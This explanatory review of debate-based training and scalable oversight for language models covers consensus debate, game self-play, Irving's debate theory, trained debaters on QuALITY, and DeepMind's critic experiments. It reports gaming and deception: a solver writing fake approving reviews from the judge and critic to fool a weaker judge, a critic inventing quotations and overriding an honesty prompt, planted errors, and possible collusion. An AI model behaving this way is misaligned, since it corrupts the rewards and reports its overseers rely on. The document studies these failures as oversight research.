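| One model alone | 60.74 | 62.79 | 2.05 |
| Competitive debate | 72.45 | 75.96 | 3.51 |
| Cooperation in AutoGen | 79.14 | 82.15 | 3.01 |

These are averages over seven benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's score when working alone fell from 39.4% to 34.9%, but its score in competitive debate rose from 37.9% to 45.5%. Better solo answers can't explain that gain. Yuan and colleagues also classified the failures in these debates and found fewer cases of agents ignoring each other's input or drifting off the task.

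Some skill seems to transfer, but the effect is modest and its nature is uncertain. The largest gain in AutoGen, 10 points on AIME, amounts to three problems out of 30. The gains in teams can't be compared directly with the gain from working alone, because the settings seem to differ in more than the number of agents. On one set of algebra questions, the original model scored 39.8% alone and 80.7% in debate, a gap so wide that prompts or answer extraction probably contributed a lot to it.

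Yuan and colleagues suggest that competitive games teach competitive skills and cooperative games teach cooperative ones. The debate results give this some support, since versions trained only on tic-tac-toe or poker did better in debate than one trained only on Hanabi. In AutoGen, however, the poker and Hanabi versions had the same average score, 81.54%. That looks more like a general improvement in handling multi-turn exchanges than an improvement in cooperation specifically.

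Playing against a copy that keeps improving did matter. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model on poker against a fixed expert, it scored zero on every other game, including a second kind of poker. The version trained by self-play could play all of them. A model that only debates one fixed opponent might become similarly narrow, but these experiments tested only games.

### Choosing between the methods

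| Method | Reward source | What the trainer updates | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus Alignment, from Samanta and colleagues | Majority answer after debate | One model that can answer alone or debate | Six responses per question to create the labels | Reinforcing errors that the copies share |
| Debate, Train, Evolve, from Srivastava and colleagues | Consensus answer after debate | One model that answers alone | Up to five rounds of debate in training, then one response per question | Shared errors, with no debate left to inspect |
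| MADA-RL, from Pulici and colleagues | Answer key | Separate adapters for three generators and three critics | About 33,800 tokens per question in use | Paying for roles that may do no better than a larger vote |
| MARSHAL, from Yuan and colleagues | Results of games | One model that plays every role | Many complete games in training, then the cost of the team it joins | Learning skills that don't transfer to the real task |

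## Training debaters by self-play to persuade a judge

Most of the methods so far reward a model for its answer, but judged debate rewards it for winning an argument. A trainer therefore needs a reason to expect true arguments to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei offered one in 2018. The first clear sign that training debaters helps a judge came in 2024, although the training seems to have worked for a different reason than the one they gave.

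### Why the truth might win

In the simplest version, the debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same, and then take turns making short statements. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. After training, the debate is optional. The model has learned to open with answers it can defend, so it can just give its opening answer.

The central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater who lies will usually lose to a copy of itself that exposes the lie, and self-play will push both copies towards true answers and the most convincing true arguments for them.

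One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows that refuting a lie can be far easier than checking a whole answer. In a small version, Alice claims there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are 6. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime.

1. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range. She gives 4 for 1 to 8, which is correct, and 3 for 9 to 16, which is one too many.
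2. Bob challenges 9 to 16. Alice splits it into 1 for 9 to 12 and 2 for 13 to 16.
3. Bob challenges 13 to 16. Alice gives 1 for 13 to 14 and 1 for 15 to 16.
4. Bob challenges 15 to 16. Alice says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob challenges 15, the judge sees that it is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

Bob could have found the extra prime in the same number of steps wherever Alice had hidden it. If she had given the true count at every stage, he would have had no error to find. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, far too many for any computer to count, the debate would take only about 1,000 steps.

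The general result uses the same idea. Let H be the judge and q the question. In a debate with one statement each, Alice's claim stands if

there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = accept

Longer debates add more alternations of "there is" and "for every". Irving and colleagues show that with enough turns and perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE. Polynomial time means the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with similarly limited memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof the judge can check.

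They hope that something similar holds for ordinary questions. If Alice recommends a vacation in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, Alice can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob can reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then has to decide one narrow point about passports instead of weighing everything about both places.

### What the argument assumes

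Perfect play does a lot of work in that result. In the prime example, Bob had to know which half of each range contained the error. If he had guessed every time, he would have had a 1 in 16 chance of following the error to the end, and would otherwise have attacked a claim that was true. For self-play to favour honesty, at least four things have to hold:

- When one debater makes a false claim, the other can find the flaw and explain it.
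- The judge decides correctly once the dispute has narrowed to a small enough point.
- Any evidence that the debaters reveal is genuine.
- Training settles near an equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy.

Irving and colleagues regard their central claim as an empirical question that may have different answers in different settings. They also describe how training could fail to converge if debaters learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and then lose to the next dishonest argument. They point out that debate isn't useful when the evidence is unavailable, such as when the question is whether a hidden coin landed heads or tails.

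Their own experiment avoided that problem because the debaters' evidence was pixels from images of handwritten digits, which they could reveal but not fake. When a weak classifier saw six pixels, the competition raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The gain is large, but selecting pixels is very different from arguing in words.

Later work has made the requirements more specific. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats debate as one part of an argument that an AI system is safe. A summary of the sketch, which set out a research agenda for the UK AI Security Institute, lists three other requirements: guarantees that training explores enough strategies, good human input, and a solution to obfuscated arguments, which are so complicated that neither debater can find the flaw.

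In June 2026, Irving told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast that none of the scalable oversight methods in use definitely works at scale. He also said that when current models argue back and forth, their accuracy declines and the exchange breaks down after a few turns. This matters because debaters must be able to find and explain flaws, and the prime example relies on a long chain of objections.

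Irving is still more hopeful about alignment in general than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the field's prospects. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records their debate about scalable oversight at a conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky said he expected that aligning superintelligent AI was beyond current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

### The record before 2025

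Early tests of judged debate gave mixed results. Arnesen and colleagues recount that several experiments with human debaters and judges between 2020 and 2022 found no benefit. In 2023, Michael and colleagues used the same set of reading questions as two of those experiments and found that debate did help human judges. They credited longer debates, letting judges ask questions, and a larger gap in knowledge between the debaters and the judges, who couldn't see the text at all. Two studies in 2024 used language models with no debate training and made them more persuasive by sampling several arguments and keeping the best. On reading questions, judges became more accurate as the debaters improved, but the study that also tested other tasks found weaker results on those.

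Anthropic made the first attempt to train debaters to persuade a judge. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan (2023) used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 to argue about a passage that the judge couldn't read. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's. Training made the debaters more persuasive. The accuracy of a judge trained alongside them on the correct answers rose from 73.1% to 77.7% on 500 new questions.

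However, those two figures compare the judge before and after its own training, each averaged over debaters of varying strength, so they show that training the judge helped. Radhakrishnan also plotted accuracy against debater strength and found no strong effect, which Arnesen and colleagues count as a failure to show that debate training significantly improves judgments. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models were not yet capable enough and didn't see the result as strong evidence against debate.

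### A reading test with a hidden text

Arnesen, Rein and Michael, at New York University, then found the effect that the Anthropic experiment had not. Their *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* uses hard multiple-choice questions about short stories from the QuALITY dataset. One debater defends the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Both debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only what they quote from it. The judge also learns whether each quote appears in the story, so a debater gains little by inventing one.

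In one debate, the question is why a family is travelling together. Debater A says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character's plan to have many children and build up a community. Debater B says they are travelling to make money, and quotes the grandfather boasting about his hundred million dollars. In the second round, B objects that A's quote is only about having children, and A objects that B's quote is a personal grievance. Both quotes are real, so the judge can't settle the question by checking them and has to decide which one better supports the debater's answer.

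Every debate has two turns. The debaters first write opening speeches without seeing each other's, and then each writes a second speech after reading both openings. The judge reads all four speeches, names a winner and gives a confidence between 50% and 100%.

### Turning the judge's confidence into training data

The judge's confidence is also the training reward, so it has to reflect how likely an answer is to be right. Arnesen and colleagues started with GPT-4-Turbo, but its stated probabilities were overconfident, and when it heard only one side it agreed 72% of the time, even though that side was right only half the time. Fine-tuning it on 1,611 transcripts with verdicts from human judges made it more accurate and much better calibrated, meaning that answers it rated 70% likely were right about 70% of the time.

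The debaters were copies of a long-context version of Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate speeches by human debaters and by GPT-4-Turbo. Then they trained by self-play, using a modified form of DPO.

Arnesen and colleagues branched each debate to get pairs of speeches to compare. They picked one debater as the target and had it write two versions of its opening speech. Each version started a separate copy of the debate, with the same opening speech from the opponent. In each copy, the target then wrote two versions of its second speech, which gave the judge four complete debates to score.

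Suppose the target is arguing that the family are missionaries, and the judge's confidence in that answer comes out like this:

| Opening speech | Second speech | Judge's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the story | Adds another quote | 0.80 |
| Quotes the story | Repeats the opening | 0.60 |
| Makes claims without quotes | Adds a quote | 0.50 |
| Makes claims without quotes | Repeats the opening | 0.30 |

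Each second speech gets the score of its own debate. Each opening speech gets the average score of the two debates that followed it, so the opening with a quote scores 0.70 and the one without scores 0.40. This gives three comparisons, one between the openings and two between the second speeches, one for each opening.

Ordinary DPO would record only which speech did better. Arnesen and colleagues also use the size of the difference, by converting it into a target probability that the first speech is preferable:

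target = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−7 × (score of first speech − score of second speech)))

The difference of 0.30 between the two openings gives a target of 0.89, and the difference of 0.20 between the second speeches gives 0.80. If two speeches had scored 0.51 and 0.50, the target would be 0.52, so training would barely distinguish between them, whereas ordinary DPO would treat the first as clearly better.

The model has an implied preference of its own, which depends on how much more likely training has made each speech:

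model's preference = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.5 × (L₁ − L₂)))

L is the logarithm of the ratio of the speech's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the original model. Training moves this preference towards the target. To match 0.89 exactly, L₁ − L₂ would have to be 4.2, making the opening with a quote about 67 times more likely relative to the other one. This increase is spread over every word of the speech, so the average change per word is small.

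Each comparison is between two speeches that defend the same answer, so the training doesn't reward the model for picking the right side. It improves arguments for wrong answers as well as right ones. The correct answer is never part of the debaters' reward, although the judge was trained on human verdicts that were right about 90% of the time.

Arnesen and colleagues used 1,252 questions and branched each side of every debate in turn, which produced 7,512 comparisons. They trained a model on these and had it debate itself to produce another 7,512. They then went back to the model from the imitation stage and trained it on both sets.

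### Debaters helped the judge and consultants did not

The fully trained model beat the version trained only by imitation in 82.5% of their debates. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when it read debates between copies of the fully trained model.

For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant, which argues without an opponent for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Training made the consultant more persuasive too, raising the share of cases in which the judge sided with it from 36% to about 50%. But the judge became no more accurate, so the consultant must have gained about as much when it argued for wrong answers as when it argued for right ones.

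The 4-point gain is small, about 17 questions out of 433. Arnesen and colleagues report a p-value below one in a million, which would be impossible with one right-or-wrong verdict per question, even if all 17 changes went in the same direction. The test presumably counts many verdicts on the same questions, so it is weaker evidence that the result would hold up on new stories or in a new training run. A better reason to believe the trend is that a separate model, trained for one-turn debates, also made the judge more accurate as the model got stronger.

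To find out why debate helped, Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways of presenting arguments. The accuracies are averages over models from different stages of training:

| Method | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant arguing for one answer | 68 |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72 |
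| Double consultancy | A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75 |
| Debate | Two debaters who can reply to each other | 77 |

All three kinds of consultancy use the same trained consultant, so the differences between them come only from how the judge sees its speeches.

Unlike single consultancy, ensembled consultancy gives the judge evidence for both answers and cancels out any general tendency to believe or doubt a speaker. Suppose the judge gives the right answer a 70% chance after hearing a consultant argue for it, and gives the wrong answer a 60% chance (leaving 40% for the right one) after hearing a consultant argue for that. If it judges the two consultancies separately, it believes both consultants and is right half the time. Averaging gives the right answer (70% + 40%) ÷ 2 = 55%, so the judge gets the question right.

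Double consultancy shows the judge the same speeches side by side, and the judge gains another 3 points from being able to compare them directly. This brings the total gain to 7 of the 9 points that separate single consultancy from debate, without any speaker replying to another.

The last 2 points could come from debaters reading and answering each other's openings, or from their having trained against an opponent. The one-turn debates separate these causes. No debater can reply in a single turn, so the judge sees the same kind of material as in a double consultancy, and only the speakers' training differs. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with debaters and consultants. From halfway through, it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was statistically significant for all but the final consultant.

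So competition during training seems to improve the speeches themselves. The benefit was also larger on harder questions. Arnesen and colleagues called a question easy if the imitation-trained debater would have defended the right answer when given a free choice, and 66% of the questions were easy by this definition. Debate beat double consultancy by 0.3 percentage points on the easy questions (82.5% to 82.2%) and by 3.7 points on the rest (65.7% to 62.0%).

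### Better evidence, but little sign of refutation

The speeches changed in ways that fit this explanation. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the imitation-trained version. The consultant quoted 70% less, though this trend varied so much that it was barely significant. The consultant also became repetitive, with 98% of what it quoted in its second speech having already appeared in its first.

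A plausible reason is that an opponent makes weak tactics easier to spot. A confident claim without evidence may persuade a judge who hears nothing else, but it is less convincing next to a speech with a relevant quote. Repetition works about equally well for true and false answers, so a speaker that learns to rely on it can become more persuasive without helping the judge.

Arnesen and colleagues also checked whether the speakers had merely learned the quirks of one judge by having GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge, score the same models. The debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that some of what the consultants learned worked mainly on the judge they had trained with. This is encouraging for debate, but both judges are OpenAI models and may share some weaknesses, so human judges would have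 been a harder test.

A debater with the wrong answer also learns to quote more, and a real quote can mislead when taken out of context, so more quotes don't necessarily mean more honest arguments. The judge benefits as long as the story contains better evidence for the right answer, which is likely for questions that have one correct answer in the text.

Refutation is central to the original argument for debate, but it doesn't seem to have contributed much. The judge was as accurate after one turn as after two, even though debaters can answer their opponents only in the second. The transcripts contain what look like rebuttals, such as the dispute over the grandfather's money, but Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that these affected the verdicts. Either the rebuttals were poor, which wouldn't be surprising from debaters this small, or the judge didn't use them. Larger models might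 write better ones.

The experiment also doesn't let debaters choose which answer to defend, a step that Irving and colleagues rely on. Still, the results give a rough idea of the incentive debaters would have if they could choose. When two equally skilled copies debate, the side with the correct answer wins 77% of the time, so a debater that could tell which answer was correct would do much better by defending it. On the harder questions the correct side wins only about 66% of the time, which weakens the incentive, and those are also the questions where the debater is most likely to choose wrongly.

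That calculation depends on the two sides being equally skilled. Radhakrishnan found that skill gaps between debaters seriously affected the judge's accuracy, so a strong debater with a false answer could beat a weak one with the truth. Self-play keeps the two sides well matched during training, which is one of its main advantages over training against a fixed opponent. It can't help if neither copy can find the flaw in an argument, and Irving has said that follow-up experiments on scalable oversight have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments.

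The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, is also a more capable model than an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and it needed help only because it didn't have access to the story. A single well-chosen quote can supply the missing information. In Google DeepMind's later experiments on maths problems, the judge had all the information but couldn't follow the reasoning, so it needed a different kind of help.

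## Reinforcement learning with a weaker judge

At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic would stop a solver from exploiting the mistakes of a weaker judge.

### One round of training

The model in training belongs to the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and had already learned to imitate example responses. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with fixed weights. When the judge tried to solve the problems itself, it got about 66% right. The solver started slightly below that accuracy and quickly passed it. Kenton and colleagues chose a weaker judge because they think AI companies may well use one generation of models to supervise the training of the next.

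The problems resemble those in AIME. Half of them were for training and the other half for measuring progress.

Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic, are the same model with different prompts. Alice's reward, r, is her share of the judge's eight votes, and Bob's is 1 − r. Each player reasons privately before writing the part that the others can read, and Bob loses some reward if his critique exceeds a word limit.

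Each question trains only one of the two roles at a time. To train Alice, the model writes several solutions, and each gets its own critique and verdict. To train Bob, it writes one solution and several critiques of it. Each role gets about half of each batch.

Debate uses the answer key only to measure accuracy. Kenton and colleagues compared it with a baseline in which the judge reads Alice's solution without a critique, and with ordinary training on verifiable rewards, where the answer key replaces the judge. Training with the answer key should give the highest accuracy, so comparing the other methods with it shows roughly how much accuracy they lose by relying on a judge.

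### Measuring how well the judge is doing

A rising reward can mean that the solver is getting better at maths or that it is getting better at fooling the judge. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the answer key. It uses four counts:

- TP, right answers that the judge accepts
- TN, wrong answers that the judge rejects
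- FP, wrong answers that the judge accepts
- FN, right answers that the judge rejects

The formula is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and a judge who is always wrong scores −1.

Suppose a solver writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are right. Early in training, the judge might do this:

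| Before hacking | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 63 | 7 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 24 |

The coefficient is (63 × 24 − 6 × 7) ÷ √(69 × 70 × 30 × 31), or about 0.69. Now suppose the solver learns to sound more convincing but doesn't get any better at maths:

| After hacking | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68 | 2 |
| Wrong answers | 25 | 5 |

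The solver's average reward has risen from 0.69 to 0.93, and the MCC has dropped to 0.25. The judge still judges 73 of the 100 solutions correctly, but that is only three more than it would get right by accepting all of them.

The coefficient also falls if the critic fools the judge. If the judge rejected half of the 70 right answers and 28 of the 30 wrong ones, the MCC would be 0.41. The solver's reward would be only 0.37, so someone looking for a suspiciously high reward would miss the problem.

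Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the MCC during training. This is reasonable, but the MCC can also fall when the solver isn't exploiting the judge. If the judge in the first table kept accepting 90% of right answers and rejecting 80% of wrong ones while the solver's accuracy rose from 66% to 77%, the MCC would fall from 0.70 to 0.67. A better solver's remaining mistakes may also be harder to catch. Small declines are therefore weak evidence of reward hacking, but a steady decline together with falling accuracy is hard to explain any other way.

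### A slightly higher peak that lasts much longer

Without a critic, the MCC fell steadily while the reward rose and accuracy declined from its early peak. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The best accuracy on the problems held back from training was:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy (%) | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 | 3 |
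| Judge who reads a critique | 74.7 | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.3 | 1 |

The answer key's lead over the judge alone is the gap that debate is supposed to close. Using the unrounded figures, the share that it closed is:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 = 0.45

Debate recovered 45% of the gap, but this figure is uncertain because the gap is small and its upper end comes from a single run. That run's accuracy was 77.3%, with a 95% interval that goes down to about 75.9%. If the true accuracy were 75.9%, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. If it were about 78.7%, which is equally far above 77.3%, the share would be 34%.

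Kenton and colleagues also calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same question as independent, when they tend to be right or wrong together. The four debate runs reached similar peaks despite using different word limits or prompts, which gives some support to the result.

The more valuable result is that accuracy lasts with debate. It levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, so stopping at almost any later point would have given close to the best result. A team without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, so it would reach the baseline's peak of 72.6% only by luck. For that team, debate's advantage is more than two points and grows with longer training. A team with known answers could stop the baseline near its peak, and would then gain only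 two points from debate.

Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, to keep the training of two players stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. This complicates the comparison, because slower training could delay hacking without preventing it. They don't report the obvious check, a baseline at the lower learning rate.

To check whether the players were still improving, "Training Reasoning Models by Self-Debate" paired versions of Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice got better at winning until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob until about 25%. After that, neither made consistent progress, and there were no clear signs of the players cycling through old strategies. The plateau in accuracy therefore seems to be a real settling point, at least for as long as training lasted.

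### What the solver and critic learned

The solutions are better evidence that the critic made a difference. Without one, Alice learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who wasn't taking part. About 90% of her solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. She also used authoritative language, took shortcuts, and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

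Late in this training, Alice attempted a problem about a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the pile in order during the day. At lunch, letter 8 has already been typed, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and that letter 9 would then arrive and be typed first.

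But letter 9 could have been typed before lunch or could arrive later in the afternoon. For each set of k letters left from the first seven, there are k + 2 possible orders, which gives a total of 704. After making her mistake, Alice wrote a page of imaginary reviews in which Bob finds no flaws and the judge finds her logic clean. The real judge repeated her argument and accepted her answer of 128.

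With a real critic, Alice stopped using most of these tricks, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. A plausible reason is that Bob is rewarded for pointing out such tricks, but Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate keeps the judge reliable.

In the best cases, the critique lets the judge rule correctly on a problem it can't solve, which was the hope behind the original argument for debate. In one problem, two positive quantities, E and F, add up to 8, and Alice had to find their smallest possible product. She found a lower limit for E of about 3.62, assumed that E could reach it, and got a product of about 15.86. Bob pointed out in a few sentences that E can't reach this limit, because the equation behind it would then have one real solution instead of the three it needs. The judge never found the correct minimum, about 15.97,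 but it could check Bob's point and correctly ruled against Alice.

Many of Bob's critiques were worse than this. He learned to nitpick the wording of problems, for example by asking whether numbers had to be real or could be complex. This sometimes won him a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. In another debate, Alice correctly solved a problem about logarithms and Bob accused her of contradicting herself. The judge went through her algebra and dismissed the objection.

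Bob behaved this way even when prompted not to. The default prompt calls him an "Honest Broker" and instructs him to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because conceding usually lowers his reward, and he argued the same way as critics whose prompt told them to make the strongest case against Alice.

In a blog post about the paper, Kenton and colleagues explain why this doesn't bother them much in principle. In deployment, they keep only Alice's first answer and discard Bob and any later turns. Bob's role is to make the training reward more accurate, so he may even lie, as long as Alice learns to write correct solutions. They compare him to a lawyer who makes the best possible case whatever the facts. This makes sense for training a good solver, but it would be a poor way to train a critic whose objections people will rely on, especially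 since Bob and Alice are the same model.

### A weaker judge, and players told to mislead

To see how much the judge's ability mattered, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its responses to under 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. They also added a version of debate in which Alice replies to Bob's critique before the judge decides. Her reply gets the same reward as her solution.

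The handicapped judge did worst without a critic, better with a critique, and best with a critique and a reply. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. With the reply, the solver came close to the accuracy it had reached in ordinary debate under the normal judge. The normal judge did not benefit from the reply, probably because a single critique was enough to keep it reliable.

The handicapped judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's, but with the extra turn it declined at about the same rate as the normal judge's did in ordinary debate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. If so, a mediocre judge could be good enough for training as long as it doesn't get worse. This fits how reinforcement learning works, because random errors tend to average out over many updates, while errors that a solver has learned to cause push every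 update the same way.

The arguments got worse with the weaker judge. Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely accused her of misreading the problem, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. His valid criticisms were almost all about copying mistakes. Alice escalated in the same style in her reply, but the reply also gave her a chance to expose a bluff. In one debate, she had correctly solved a problem with the equation xʸ = yˣ, and Bob vaguely urged the judge to look closely at one of her derivatives. She answered that the derivative was standard and explained what it was for, and the judge ruled in her favour.

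In another set of experiments, the prompts told the players to mislead the judge. Alice's prompt told her to solve each problem privately and then plant one subtle error that changed the final answer. She did this poorly at first. Some of her solutions ended in answers that didn't follow from the earlier steps, and one included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With both the normal and the handicapped judge, she eventually learned to ignore the prompt, as described earlier, and debate kept its advantage over the baseline.

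Alice probably learned to ignore the misleading prompt because a correct solution is easier to defend than a planted error and so earned more reward. In the baseline with the handicapped judge, the prompt even slowed hacking. Alice spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore it, and by then her rewards were already high, so she had less to gain from tricks.

The reward overrode Bob's "Honest Broker" prompt in the same way, so training can override good instructions as easily as bad ones. Kenton and colleagues call the misleading prompts a relatively mild test, because a tendency to deceive learned in earlier training might be much harder to remove than an instruction. They add in their blog post that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players are trying to win. Two copies that already shared a hidden aim could collude, and these experiments don't test that.

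### Why the critic needs a word limit

In early experiments, Bob's critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, and because the judge was biased towards long responses, Bob was soon winning on almost every problem. Alice's accuracy collapsed because nearly all her solutions lost, whether or not they were correct, so the reward no longer distinguished good solutions from bad ones.

Bob has an advantage because he can read Alice's solution and tailor his attack to it, while her solution has to withstand any attack he might choose. To balance the game, Kenton and colleagues limited his visible critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and left his private reasoning unlimited. Training and peak accuracy were similar under all three limits. At 150 words, though, Bob became more aggressive and could occasionally dominate, so the game may already be less balanced at that length.

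They conclude that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. They contrast their results with those of a concurrent study, in which the solver also improved but the critic increasingly fooled the judge. Success therefore depends on the details of the game, and debate can't simply be added to a training run as a safeguard.

A word limit also prevents Bob from fully explaining some errors to the judge. He needed only a few sentences for the error about E and F, but other errors take a page to explain. If Alice learns that these errors go unpunished, she may make more of them. The problem would presumably be worse for longer proofs and more open-ended work.

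It is also unclear how a team would choose the limit without an answer key. Kenton and colleagues could use accuracy to check whether a limit worked. A team without an answer key could still see a problem if the critic won nearly every debate, but it would have difficulty telling a critic that wins slightly too often from one that finds real mistakes.

### Whether the critic has to learn too

Debate complicates training, so Kenton and colleagues tried two simpler ways to help the judge without a critic. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions. Alice hacked this judge even faster than the baseline, because its preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the other, Alice had to write her solution in short numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format interfered with her reasoning.

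They also tried using existing models with fixed weights as the critic. The results were similar to the baseline or worse, so they concluded that training Bob alongside Alice is essential. However, these experiments were preliminary, and the paper gives no figures for them.

Arcadia Alignment, a scalable oversight research group, reached a different result in 2026 using best-of-N selection, which takes less compute than training. The group sampled many responses from a model and selected the ones the judge scored highest. This stands in for training because both make high-scoring responses more common.

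For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. With replies, this came to about 52,500 responses per question and cost roughly $500. A weaker open model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, judged each debate with a single word, "yes" or "no", and the probability it gave to "yes" became the solution's score.

The strength of the selection can then be varied without sampling anything new. If n solutions are drawn at random from a pool of N and the best is kept, the probability of ending up with the solution that ranks k-th from the bottom is:

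(k ÷ N)ⁿ − ((k − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ

With a pool of 50 and ten draws, the formula selects the top solution 18% of the time and almost never selects one in the middle of the ranking. The same formula, with the ranking reversed, selects the critiques that hurt a solution most.

This makes it possible to separate the effect of having a critic from the effect of having a better one. Suppose the judge gives these scores to two solutions:

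| Solution | No critique | Average critique | Most damaging critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but persuasive | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Right | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Without a critic, the wrong solution ranks first. An average critique is enough to put the right one ahead. The most damaging critique widens its lead but doesn't change which solution is selected, so a better critic doesn't help in this case.

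The real results looked much like this. Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions from three benchmarks covering programming, visual grid puzzles, and formal proofs in the language Lean. Selecting solutions with the judge alone lowered accuracy on programming but raised it on the puzzles by about 20 points. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, but selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference. A round of replies helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with proofs. A further test on 30 randomly chosen questions showed the same general trends.

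A follow-up comment on their post offers an explanation. Having more critiques helps because it allows averaging the judge's scores over all of them or picking the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, but picking the most damaging critique had very little, except on programming questions with replies.

The published examples also show why a more damaging critique isn't necessarily a better one. One programming question asks how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposed solution was a wrong formula. A weak critique failed to find a case where the formula gives the wrong answer, and the judge gave the solution a score of 0.59. A stronger critique tested two arms of length 1, said the answer should be 4 when the formula gives 6, and lowered the score to 0.

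Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the correct answer is 5. The first step reaches one end, and each later attempt to reach the other end takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The critique correctly concluded that the formula fails but gave the wrong answer. Selection rewarded it for a confidently stated calculation that happened to support a true conclusion.

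| | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning that changes the weights | Selection among samples from a fixed model |
| Tasks | Competition-style maths | Programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs |
| Size | Three baseline runs and four debate runs, plus preliminary runs with a fixed critic | 28 selected questions and 30 random ones |
| Private reasoning for the debaters | Yes | No |
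| Effect of a fixed critic | No better than having none | Generally raised accuracy |
| Effect of improving the critic | Essential, in the researchers' view | Little or none on average |

Neither study settles the matter. Arcadia Alignment call their evidence on this point inconclusive because 28 questions with limited sampling aren't enough to detect a small benefit. Their critic also had no private reasoning, so it often reported several nonexistent flaws before finding a real one. By then, the judge had good reason to discount its claims. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the fixed critics may have failed for reasons other than being fixed, such as being a poor match for the solver or the judge.

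Both results could also be correct. In reinforcement learning, a solver can reuse a trick it learned on an earlier question, which it can't do under selection because selection starts afresh on every question. These tricks seem to carry over well. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the solver trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised, but the gap was far smaller for the solver trained with the judge alone. They suspect that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific.

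A fixed critic also has blind spots, and over a long training run the solver could learn to exploit them on every question, just as it exploits the judge's. A critic that keeps learning can adapt to these exploits. On this view, a prompted critic is enough for light optimisation, and a learning critic is necessary only under the stronger optimisation of full training. The best test would be a full training run with a frozen copy of the starting model as the critic, using the same word limit and judge as the main experiment.

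### What it costs and where it applies

Debate takes more training steps than the baseline to reach its peak, and every solution needs a critique as well as a verdict. Using one set of weights for both roles saves memory, but learning one role may interfere with learning the other. Separate models would avoid this but use twice the memory. Debate adds no overhead after training, because the finished model answers alone.

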